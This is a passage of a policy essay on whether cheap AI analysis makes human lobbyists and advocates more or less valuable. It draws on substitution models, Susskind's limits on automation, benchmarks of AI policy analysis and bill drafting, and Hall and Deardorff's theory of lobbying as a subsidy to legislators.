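AI has reached the desk work first, but that would also be true if it were going to take over the rest of the work a few years later. The case therefore depends on reasons why people would remain necessary.

### Mediators, advisers and simulators

In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, describes three tools that could help people make better decisions about AI, which he calls mediator, advisor and simulator AIs.

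An AI mediator would take confidential information from both sides of a negotiation and suggest the best compromise by criteria they had agreed on. Suppose an AI developer would accept a delay of up to 45 days for outside testing, while a group of security researchers insists on at least 30. Neither wants to reveal its limit first, but each could tell the mediator, which might propose 37 days. Both sides would need to be extremely sure that the mediator kept their secrets, so Brundage suggests that they have their own AIs examine it beforehand.

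An AI adviser would give officials expert help and perhaps steer a committee away from groupthink, using more computing time for the most important decisions. An AI simulator would challenge a decision-maker's assumptions by imitating people in unfamiliar situations. The testing campaign could use a simulator to rehearse a hearing.

All three leave the decision to people. The developer and the researchers must still accept the 37 days and keep their word. But the tools would also do some of the work that supporters of the third view expect to remain human. A coalition's director now spends many hours privately finding out what each member will accept, which the mediator would do. An aide with a good AI adviser may not need a lobbyist to explain what a data center is. Brundage calls these uses "quite speculative", and the essay makes a better case that AI can improve decisions than that it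 will leave advocates with more to do.

### How officials should divide the work

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) advises policymakers on which work to give to language models and which to keep for people. The researchers, from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesizing it and drafting policy. They think a language model can help with all four. It can search more text than a team could read, compare documents, and produce a first overview for experts to question. They think drafting is perhaps its strongest use at present.

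CRAFT stands for control, rigor, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should choose their own tools and remain able to work without them. They should check a model's output against original sources, and a named person should answer for each decision the model contributed to. They should also look for groups and ideas that the model has underrepresented, and disclose how they used it, in more detail if it shaped a policy's substance and not just its wording.

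Following these principles takes human time. If a model drafts 100 memos a week and a specialist needs an hour to check each one, checking them all takes two and a half full-time jobs. An office could have a second model check them, but Fourie and colleagues want human experts to test the results. They also warn that officials who rely on models may gradually lose their own analytical skills, which they need to check the models' work.

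These recommendations describe how officials ought to work, so they cannot show that officials will follow them or that unchecked AI would do worse. But Fourie and colleagues also treat policymakers' attention as scarce amid too much information, which helps explain why advocates might gain from cheap AI. Once every interest group can send a committee a competent 20-page report each week, the aide has to decide which ones to open, and one way is to choose those from people they know and trust. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes the people policymakers rely on as knowledgeable and likable. AI can give everyone much of the knowledge, which would leave personal relationships as the main difference between groups.

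### The formula for two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can stand in for another. Let A be the amount of analysis a campaign has, H the amount of human contact, and Q the campaign's influence on a decision. If the two inputs have equal weight, then

Q = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ determines how easily A can replace H. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which measures how strongly a buyer shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% change in relative price shifts the ratio of the two inputs by about 2%. When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, the elasticity is infinite and Q is their average. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input limits Q. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) applies the same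 formula to an office that produces reports with software and human analysts.

Suppose a campaign starts with one unit of each input, so Q is also 1. AI then raises A to 100 while H stays at 1. The table shows the new level of influence and how it changes if the campaign next doubles either its analysis or its human contact.

| Elasticity of substitution | A = 100, H = 1 | A = 200, H = 1 | A = 100, H = 2 |
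|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |
| 2 | about 30 | about 57 | about 33 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and Q is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. A hundred times as much analysis therefore nearly doubles the campaign's influence, and even an infinite amount would only raise it to 2. Doubling human contact as well would nearly double influence again, whereas it would add just 1% if analysis and human contact were perfect substitutes.

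An extra unit of contact also becomes more valuable at an elasticity of 2, adding about 2.3 to Q after AI, compared with about 0.46 before. In this formula, cheap analysis makes advocates more useful unless the two inputs are perfect substitutes. But whether a donor should buy more advocacy or more analysis also depends on prices. Suppose a director splits the budget equally between people and analysis, and the price of analysis then falls by 90%. The best plan cuts the share spent on people to 9% if the elasticity is 2, but raises it to 76% if the elasticity is 0.5.

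All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured this elasticity for policy work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, but that is for traditional capital and labor. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates 1.17 for tasks that AI affects, but the standard error is 1.64, which makes the estimate far too imprecise to distinguish between 0.5 and 2.

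Early experience with AI may not settle the question either. In Steele and Cruz's example, an office that produces 10 reports doubles the efficiency of its software. Its output rises to 13.3 reports at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 14.8 at an elasticity of 5, a difference that would be easy to miss in a real office. With a hundredfold improvement, output would be about 20 and 434 reports, respectively.

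Some of the companies best equipped to use AI for advocacy still pay people to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic have AI labor in-house, but in the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, each a record or a sharp increase, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). They also faced the prospect of much tougher regulation that year, which could explain the increase even if AI had not made human advocates more valuable.

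### When every task is essential

A real campaign has more than two inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". In their simulation, output after twenty years is only 4% higher with faster automation than with steady growth. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks.

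Their history of automation supports the idea of bottlenecks but is less reassuring for advocates. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have had almost no productivity growth up to 2023, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. A campaign in the same position would gain little from a better report-writing model and a lot from a model that could handle one of its remaining human tasks. People would therefore pay more to automate the tasks that limit the campaign most.

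Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply together. If the campaign's report has a quality of 0.8 and its briefing 0.5, the result is 0.4. If AI writes a perfect report, the result rises to 0.5. If the analyst also uses the time saved to prepare and raises the briefing to 0.7, the result rises to 0.7, and two-thirds of the total gain comes from the human task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that adding up the automated tasks in a job overstates how many workers AI will displace.

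That gain depends on the analyst being good at briefings. A lobbying professional quoted in The Lobby Monitor's *AI in lobbying* (2026) calls client-facing work "a completely different skill set" from the routine jobs that new employees usually start with. Those jobs have also served as training, so a firm that gives them all to AI will need another way to develop senior lobbyists. A donor who wants experienced advocates in 2032 may have to pay for junior staff now, even if a model could do their current work.

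There must also be enough demand for the remaining work. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers who automate 90% of their job might do much more of the other 10%, or there might be fewer lawyers. Cheaper legal help can attract new clients, but congressional aides' time is limited. If every group hires more lobbyists, most of the benefit will go to the people whose calls the aides already return. The third view is therefore more convincing as a reason to keep experienced advocates than to hire many new ones. Hiring makes more sense for work with room to grow, such as organizing citizens in districts where no one has asked them to take part.

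### Susskind's limits on automation

In *A World Without Work* (2026), the economist Daniel Susskind argues that people who feared mass unemployment in the past tended to underestimate how much new technology complements human work. He thinks AI could eventually weaken that effect, but he identifies three kinds of limit that might leave work for people even if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people.

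He calls one of them the *general equilibrium limit*. Even if Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should spend his working hours playing football, because his time is worth far more there. In the same way, the computing power needed to brief an aide might be worth more if used to design drugs, in which case a person would give the briefing, even if that person were no better than the AI at anything.

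A *preference limit* exists when people want a human to do something. For example, people still follow human chess although computers play far better. Chess also suggests that people may complement machines only temporarily. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a machine played as a team, and for a time such a team could beat a machine alone. Today it is unclear whether the person adds anything. An analyst who improves an AI system's memo may likewise be useful only until the model improves. An aide who simply wants to deal with a person is more like the chess fan, whose interest doesn't depend on humans playing better than computers.

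A *moral limit* exists when people believe that a human ought to do a task. Many think a human judge should pass sentence, however good a machine's decisions are, because someone must bear responsibility for the sentence. Policy work has similar cases, including voting on a law and speaking for the people it affects.

Susskind doubts that any of these limits is secure. Comparative advantage may leave people with some tasks but not enough demand to pay them a living wage. Preferences can change, especially if the automated service becomes much better, and people may even come to prefer machines. Moral objections will not last if they depend on results. For example, someone who wants a human judge because humans currently explain their decisions better should change their mind when AI explains them better. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who thinks that only a human may judge another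 human, though Susskind expects that better results will test even this conviction.

He also thinks professionals often confuse how they have always solved a problem with what their clients want. Accountants valued their personal touch, but many customers just wanted to file a tax return and switched to software. Likewise, an aide who meets a lobbyist to get reliable facts about the district may stop once there is an easier way to get them. But if the aide wants to know that a real person cares enough to come, better software will not replace the meeting. How much lobbying is of each kind is an empirical question.

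### What would refute this view

The complement argument would fail if AI could do the work of human contact as well as analysis. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection to Jones's forecasts of slow growth, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. In the formula, if AI raises H from 1 to 100 by doing everything that meetings and relationships used to do, while the elasticity stays at 0.5 and A at 100, Q rises from 1.98 to 100. One more unit of human work then adds only 0.5%.

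80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* reports that experts in 2017 expected social skills to be among the hardest to automate. People now commonly use AI for therapy, which shows that many will discuss private matters with a machine. But therapy differs from lobbying, because a patient doesn't have to consider whether the chatbot represents a client with a stake in the next vote. 80,000 Hours still expects political skills to keep their value, because citizens will want real people making decisions "for a while longer".

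Wages could depend heavily on whether AI automates all work or only nearly all of it. The guide describes a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold by about 2037 and then fall to zero once AI can do everything. If people are still needed for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising. A donor who trains advocates is betting that their work will be part of that 1%, or at least stay there long enough to justify the cost of training them.

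The argument would also fail if officials stopped wanting human contact, which would reduce the weight on H in the formula. If that weight fell from 50% to 1% while H stayed at 1, the campaign's influence at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 1.98 to about 50, even if AI had become no better at building relationships.

Something similar happened to bank clerks. As cash machines spread from the mid-1990s, the number of clerks per American branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more. Total employment of clerks rose for two decades, and they spent more time talking to customers. Then online banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch, and employment declined. For the testing campaign, the equivalent would be aides asking an AI system about the bill instead of calling the lobbyist. A funder could watch for this by tracking how often aides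 accept meetings, and whether groups with few advocates but plenty of AI labor get their amendments adopted as often as groups with large lobbying teams.

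## How well AI does policy analysis, modeling and drafting

All three views assume that AI can do much of a campaign's desk work, or soon will. How much money this saves depends on the quality of the work, because someone has to check and correct it. A 90% cut in the cost of the testing campaign's desk work would leave $60,000 a year for computing and for people to review the output. If reviewing a document takes a quarter as long as writing it did, the campaign can save at most 75%.

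AI probably comes closest to replacing human work in monitoring. State lawmakers and lobbyists already use it to transcribe hearings posted on YouTube, which helps them follow hundreds of bills across states, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business. The model searched the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for park and water projects that equipment sellers would want to hear about early. A campaign could search for hearings on AI in the same way. The evidence on analysis, modeling and drafting is more mixed.

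### Analysis

In one of the first tests, Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (2024), retired senior public servants graded briefing notes written by people, by a language model, and by a model with a human editor. The graders did not find the model's unedited notes useful, but thought such notes might help a human analyst.

In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on about 21,000 questions about American and Chinese policy. The models scored 46% to 59% on American questions that required recalling a fact, and 66% to 77% on those that required applying a policy to a situation. About nine in ten of the American recall questions were about dates or particular articles, which a model with web access can now look up, so the weakness in recall matters much less than it did.

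The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, got worse results on a simpler task. Hoping to clear a backlog of bill summaries, it tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026). Many of those results probably came from models that are now out of date, and the service plans to test ChatGPT, Claude and three other products in fiscal 2027. But the same standard applies to a campaign, which would also publish summaries under its own name.

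METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025, the best model's limit was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the limit was doubling about every 3.6 months. An experienced analyst could write a short report in 27 hours, which is more than three working days.

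A campaign can't publish reports that have a 50% chance of containing a serious mistake. If a model makes serious mistakes at a constant rate, one that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete 8.7-hour tasks 80% of the time and two-hour tasks 95% of the time. A director who wanted 95% reliability would have to divide the report into two-hour pieces and have someone check each one before the model continued.

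The measurement also depends on which tasks METR chooses. When METR updated its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear right answers leave out the mess of real work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than METR's estimates. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Policy analysis has even fewer clear right answers than programming, so the 27-hour figure probably overstates how much of it a model can do unsupervised.

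Epoch AI has run a test that is closer to a think tank's work. In February 2026, one of its senior researchers tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) then tested models on a larger set of the organization's regular tasks, using the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average.

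Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top average to about 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models then tested met the employee standard on any task. A report that earns 82% of the points can still be unusable if it misses the main finding. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to identify what mattered most. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poor reviewers of each other. However, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor on the analysis of a data center.

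For the testing campaign, this suggests that a model could already list the published ways an outside test might fail, but an analyst would still have to decide which ones the committee needs to hear about. Given the jump from 65% to 82%, models may soon be able to make that decision too.

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested whether language models can infer why a legislator proposes a law. They took 15 Romanian proposals, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it, and gave six models a description of the legal changes without the memorandum. Each model had to write the most likely justification five times per proposal, for a total of 450 texts. Another language model then scored each text from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched the official justification.

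GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 all averaged above 4.6, while three open-weight Llama models, which anyone can download, averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. The average across all the models was 4.53 for procedural amendments and laws that carried out European Union directives, but 3.93 for a proposal to set aside money for a particular religious institution. That gap is bigger than it looks, because the judge never gave a score below 3. The models had information about why countries adopt EU directives but not about why someone wanted to fund that institution, so the reasons they gave for the funding were guesses, though they still read like real justifications.

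Small factual errors were also easy to miss. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for factual accuracy, and its mistakes included invented article numbers and wrong dates. A busy aide might trust a text like this because its structure and vocabulary are correct.

The scores are not very precise. The judge tended to reward longer answers, and the top three models wrote about twice as much as the others. The answer key was also an official memorandum, which gives only the reasons a legislator is willing to publish, so a model that guessed the real political motive might have lost points for it. Newer models will make fewer factual errors but have the same difficulty with motives that nobody has written down.

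### Modeling

Modeling a law's effects begins with finding the right numbers. OpenAI has published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). One assignment is to calculate how much California's Medicaid program spends on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

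How useful that is depends on whether the model gets the same questions wrong each time. If every question were equally hard, the model would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt, because 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.62. The campaign could then ask each question five times and take the most common answer, which would be right more than 99% of the time. But the model may get the same questions wrong on every attempt, perhaps because it always picks the wrong column of a budget table. In that case repetition wouldn't help, and the campaign would need a person who knows the data.

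The testing bill is also hard to analyze because developers have the best figures on what outside tests cost and how long they delay a release, and may not publish them. An AI model can estimate the costs from similar industries, as a human economist would, but a developer's lobbyist can reply that the real figure is higher.

Forecasts are easier to check than cost estimates, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval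 Summer 2026 Results*. In spring 2025, their lead had been 20 points.

A campaign can probably now get an AI forecast of whether Congress will pass the testing bill by the end of 2027 that is about as good as a professional's. A director has more use for a forecast of how much the chance of passage would rise if the campaign raised the threshold so that the law covered three companies instead of eight. The campaign will introduce only one version, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. AI's success at ordinary forecasting is a reason to take its answers to such questions seriously, but it doesn't directly test them.

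Researchers have also tried simulating legislators and voters, and Lucau and Voicu review several attempts. In one from 2025, Kreutner and colleagues had a language model play members of the European Parliament and predict their votes. It achieved an F1 score of 0.793, where 1 would be perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of a given vote that were correct with the share of actual votes of that kind that it predicted. Another group reproduced the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election with simulated voters, but the results were unstable across the three models it used. Lucau and Voicu also warn that such simulations are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

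High accuracy across a whole legislature can be misleading, since most members usually vote with their party. If 420 of the 435 members of the House did so on the testing bill, a program that predicted votes from party alone would get 97% of them right. It would get the other 15 wrong, and those votes might decide the result. To predict them, a model would need information about what each of those members wants and what their leaders have offered them.

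### Machine comments on proposed rules

The agency writing the testing law's detailed rules would normally publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. AI could write the comments the campaign would want to submit.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected ten years of this correspondence from 44 federal agencies, including 17,198 proposed rules, 22,400 final rules and 42.3 million comments. They used language models to divide rules into provisions and comments into claims, and then to match the claims with provisions and with the agencies' responses. People who checked a sample found these labels 95% accurate.

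Comments can change a rule. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that the agency had modified or added. The agency copied wording into the final text from about 11% of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to added ones. Comments are also better informed than their reputation suggests, since about 30% contain specialized material such as references to statutes.

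DOCKETBench, the benchmark built from this dataset, covers 558 rulemakings and 43,371 human claims. Spangher and colleagues gave the proposed rules to five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama) and asked, in effect, how each rule should change. Of the models' claims, 18% to 30% matched a claim that a real commenter had made on the same rule. In style and type of argument, 65% to 82% of what the models wrote had a human counterpart.

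The table compares the claims of GPT-5-mini, a small and older model, with those of human commenters.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| appeal to values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| draw on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The models also covered provisions more evenly. They commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, whereas human commenters together addressed 46% and concentrated on a few of those. An agency that relied on the models' comments would learn a little about most provisions but might miss the ones people were angry about.

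The machine comments could still be good despite their low match with human comments. More than half of the models' claims made a new point about a topic that a commenter had raised, and some of those points may have been good. Spangher and colleagues measured how closely the models represented the public and deliberately did not judge whether the public was right.

The lack of opposition is partly due to the question the models were asked. Asking how a rule should change invites amendments, and a campaign that wants to defeat a rule can tell the model to argue against it. Spangher and colleagues tried something similar by telling the models to write as a labor union, a company or another kind of commenter. This changed which side the models took but had little effect on their arguments. A model writing as a union took the union's side but argued mostly about procedure and cost. About three-quarters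 of real unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. These role instructions never raised the share of matching claims by more than 2.2 percentage points.

Giving the models more information helped more. When Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-5 studies, statutes and other facts from comments on other rules, its share of matching claims rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. They conclude that the models lack information rather than instructions. Consistent with this, GPT-5 without the extra facts did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which matched 19.6%.

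Spangher and colleagues ran both those models at a low reasoning-effort setting. A current model that spent an hour reading union websites, accident reports and comments on earlier rules would probably score much higher. It would find the safety arguments unions have published, but not accidents that union members never reported to anyone. If the prompt required personal experience, the model would have to invent it.

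### AI-written bills in the House

The US House of Representatives already has some experience with AI-drafted bills. Its Office of Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal language. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office drafts by Claude and ChatGPT. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers spent longer fixing such drafts than they would have needed to write the bills themselves.

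A typical error is to define "state" as the 50 states, which can unintentionally shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal program. Other drafts cite the wrong section of existing law. The testing bill could have a similar gap in its definitions. If it applied to any company that "trains" an advanced model, it might miss a company that buys a finished model, modifies it and releases the result.

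Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI would also miss the differences between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. These differences affect how much money people receive. A $1,000 credit cuts a tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone in the 22% bracket $220. Someone who owes no tax may get nothing from either, but could still receive a grant.

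Ballou's example differs from a wrong citation because choosing between a credit and a grant is a policy decision. A good drafter would notice that the sponsor hadn't decided, and ask. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, worked. Members first discussed a proposal as a concept, then Hussey questioned their staff about its consequences and the alternatives before anyone wrote legal text. An aide who asks a chatbot for a finished bill skips that conversation. TaxProf Blog suggests making AI part of the conversation instead, with drafters and the model going back and forth repeatedly. In the testing campaign, for instance, a model could list the decisions the sponsor still has to make before anyone drafts a clause.

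The scale of the problem is uncertain because nobody has published how many hours the attorneys spend on AI drafts. The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, only 5.7% more than in the same part of the previous one. A widely quoted increase of 72% covers only the first 60 days. The office's 78 attorneys handle an average of about 23 requests each per month. At that rate, a few extra hours per draft could cause serious delays even if the number of requests hardly grew. The attorneys are also less experienced than before, and 58% have served for less than ten years. Politico found no case of either chamber voting on a bill written entirely by AI.

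The value of an AI draft also depends on who would otherwise have written it. "A lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns," Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Transformer, and AI may do better than some of them. The office's head, Warren Burke, has testified that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it. For a small nonprofit, a model's first draft may well be an improvement, but if every nonprofit sends one, the office's 78 attorneys have to repair them all.

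### Officials who use AI themselves

The aides who receive a campaign's work increasingly use AI too. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. The survey found that AI informed the views of 27% of them, up from 17% in 2025. That makes AI about as common a source as experts and web searches.

Surveys of government workers give very different figures for AI use. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, surveyed 185 officials and reported in October 2026 that most government workers use AI daily for routine tasks. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) bases its figure on a survey of 3,335 public servants described in ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026). But a Hoover Institution survey of American civil servants found that only one in four used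 generative AI for work and one in six used it weekly. The surveys asked different people at different times, and GovAI's sample is too small to settle the matter. GovAI's respondents didn't use AI more widely because they doubted its accuracy and security.

The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen members of Congress and aides for a story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use. One Republican aide uses it to write amendments to spending bills. The subcommittee he works for has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write questions for them. House rules forbid staff to give a chatbot constituents' personal information or let it finalize legislation, but most of the aides said they didn't know the rules,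 and nobody could name a case of the rules being enforced.

In the most public mistake, a staff member for Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill with a chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna replied that most staff use AI. Other offices are more careful. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final speeches, and the office runs unannounced checks.

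Offices have turned to AI partly because they are short of people. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that the agencies that supply Congress with expertise have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. An aide who once had to wait for an expert to call back can now ask a chatbot, and may first see the testing campaign's arguments in its answer. This gives the campaign a reason to publish its reports where AI systems can find them.

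At least seven federal agencies also use AI to help analyze public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. If an agency's model behaves like the models they tested, it may summarize 10,000 comments as a set of procedural concerns and omit the safety arguments. A campaign's carefully written comment could then fail to reach the official it was meant for.

### Which faults better models will remove

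Some of these faults should soon disappear. Wrong citations are the clearest case, since software can check them against existing law. The House already has a program that shows how a bill would change the US Code and reports an error when it can't place a change with confidence. General models are also improving at legal work. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Claude Fable 5.2 on a test that gives no credit for work containing an invented citation or other serious factual error. A model that checks every definition against similar laws should also catch the problem with "state". Choosing the main finding of a report is harder, but Epoch's scores suggest that models are getting better at that too.

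Better reasoning will help less with facts that the model has no way to find. Suppose the committee chair will never accept a threshold based on computing power, because a company in the chair's district would fall just above it. The chair has told two colleagues and written nothing down. A very good model may guess the reason, but the campaign would be foolish to rewrite its bill on a guess. Someone has to ask the chair's staff, who have to be willing to answer. The same goes for a developer's real testing costs and for the least that a union will accept in return for its support. Sometimes the chair hasn't thought about the question yet and will decide during the conversation.

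AI can make good use of what people have already learned from their contacts. One Republican aide gave Claude years of text messages and all of his phone contacts, and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. When his boss wanted to talk about surveillance law on television, Claude immediately found a contact the aide had approached on the subject before. A campaign could do the same with its meeting notes. With good notes on the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings, a new employee could use a model to find out which offices had objected to what. A group that had saved its money instead of holding meetings could use the same model but would have no notes to give it.

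Such records lose value as aides change jobs and members change their minds, so a campaign has to keep meeting people to keep the records current. Aides may also say less if they expect their remarks to end up in a chatbot. A lobbyist who hears in confidence what the chair will accept might have to keep it out of the database, and the model would then draft without it.

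## Whether lobbying works through information or through relationships

A lobbyist who gets a committee aide to add outside testing to a bill may have succeeded through information or through relationships. If lobbyists mainly supply information, AI can take over much of their work, and a donor can wait and buy the same service later as computing time. If they mainly supply access and trust, cheaper analysis won't replace them. Political scientists and economists have studied the question for decades, mostly in the US Congress. None of the main studies involved AI, so they show what officials valued when good analysis was expensive.

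### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) begins with facts that had puzzled earlier researchers. Lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, even though undecided ones would be the better targets if lobbyists bought votes or changed minds. The contributions also look too small to buy much. The median contribution from a political action committee, a fund that gives to candidates, was well under $1,000, and by one estimate farm groups secured votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180 each. Legislators also regularly meet think tanks and nonprofits that give them no money.

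Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists subsidize legislators' work. A legislator cares about many issues, but progress on each takes work and the staff is small. A lobbyist specializes in one issue and can provide the office with policy analysis, political intelligence (such as which colleagues are wavering) and labor, such as writing a speech. This help lets the office do more on that issue without changing the legislator's opinions. Lobbyists therefore help their strongest supporters most, because an opponent would waste the help or use it against them.

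The effect depends on the kind of help. Suppose a senator's office spends 10% of its time on AI policy, and a lobbyist saves it 20 hours by writing a speech the senator had already decided to give. In Hall and Deardorff's model, the office divides the extra time as it divides the rest, so AI policy gets two of the 20 hours. They call this a simple grant, and think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, where the office has to contribute its own time to get the benefit. For example, a lobbyist might suggest a good amendment, and the senator might tell an aide to drop everything else and develop it with the lobbyist. Each hour on that issue now achieves more than an hour on any other, so the office shifts time toward it.

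The legislator also contributes things no lobbyist has, such as the right to offer the amendment and the goodwill of colleagues. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change minds only when a legislator's views are weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. The testing bill might reach that point in the last week before a floor vote, after a year or more of work with its supporters.

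### What free AI labor would do to the subsidy

Suppose an aide does one unit of work per hour on any issue, and the testing campaign adds one more unit for each hour the aide spends on its bill. An hour on the bill then achieves twice as much as an hour on anything else. If the office gets a free AI system that adds nine units to every hour of work on any issue, an hour on the testing bill achieves 11 units and an hour on anything else achieves 10. The campaign still adds one unit per hour, but its bill's advantage has shrunk from 100% to 10%, so the aide has much less reason to put other work aside.

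The campaign could also use AI to raise its contribution from one unit to ten, which would restore the two-to-one advantage if the office could use the extra work. But the office gains nothing from a second copy of an analysis that its own AI can produce in a minute. The campaign needs to bring something the office's AI can't supply, such as a private count of votes or a union's agreement to the latest text.

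In Hall and Deardorff's terms, free AI labor is a simple grant to every office. Legislators would use most of it on issues they already cared about. Opponents of the testing bill would get as much of it as supporters, whereas a lobbyist helps only one side. Once every office has plenty of analysis, progress depends on the legislator's time, the favors colleagues owe and space on a committee's agenda. A lobbyist who can save the legislator an afternoon of negotiation would be more valuable than before.

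Free AI labor might also make lobbying fairer. *A model of political corruption* (Marginal Revolution, 2011) quotes Matt Yglesias's summary of an argument by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who says that legislators arrive in Washington with several causes and end up working on the ones that wealthy interests will help with. A legislator with good AI could keep working on a cause that has no rich backers.

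But nonprofits could lose from the change. Hall and Deardorff attribute nonprofits' access partly to their research, which has a reputation for accuracy. If every office can produce good research itself, the testing campaign loses some of its access, while an AI developer's lobbyists keep their connections to former colleagues in Congress and to donors. How much the campaign would suffer depends on how much those connections matter.

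### The price of a connection

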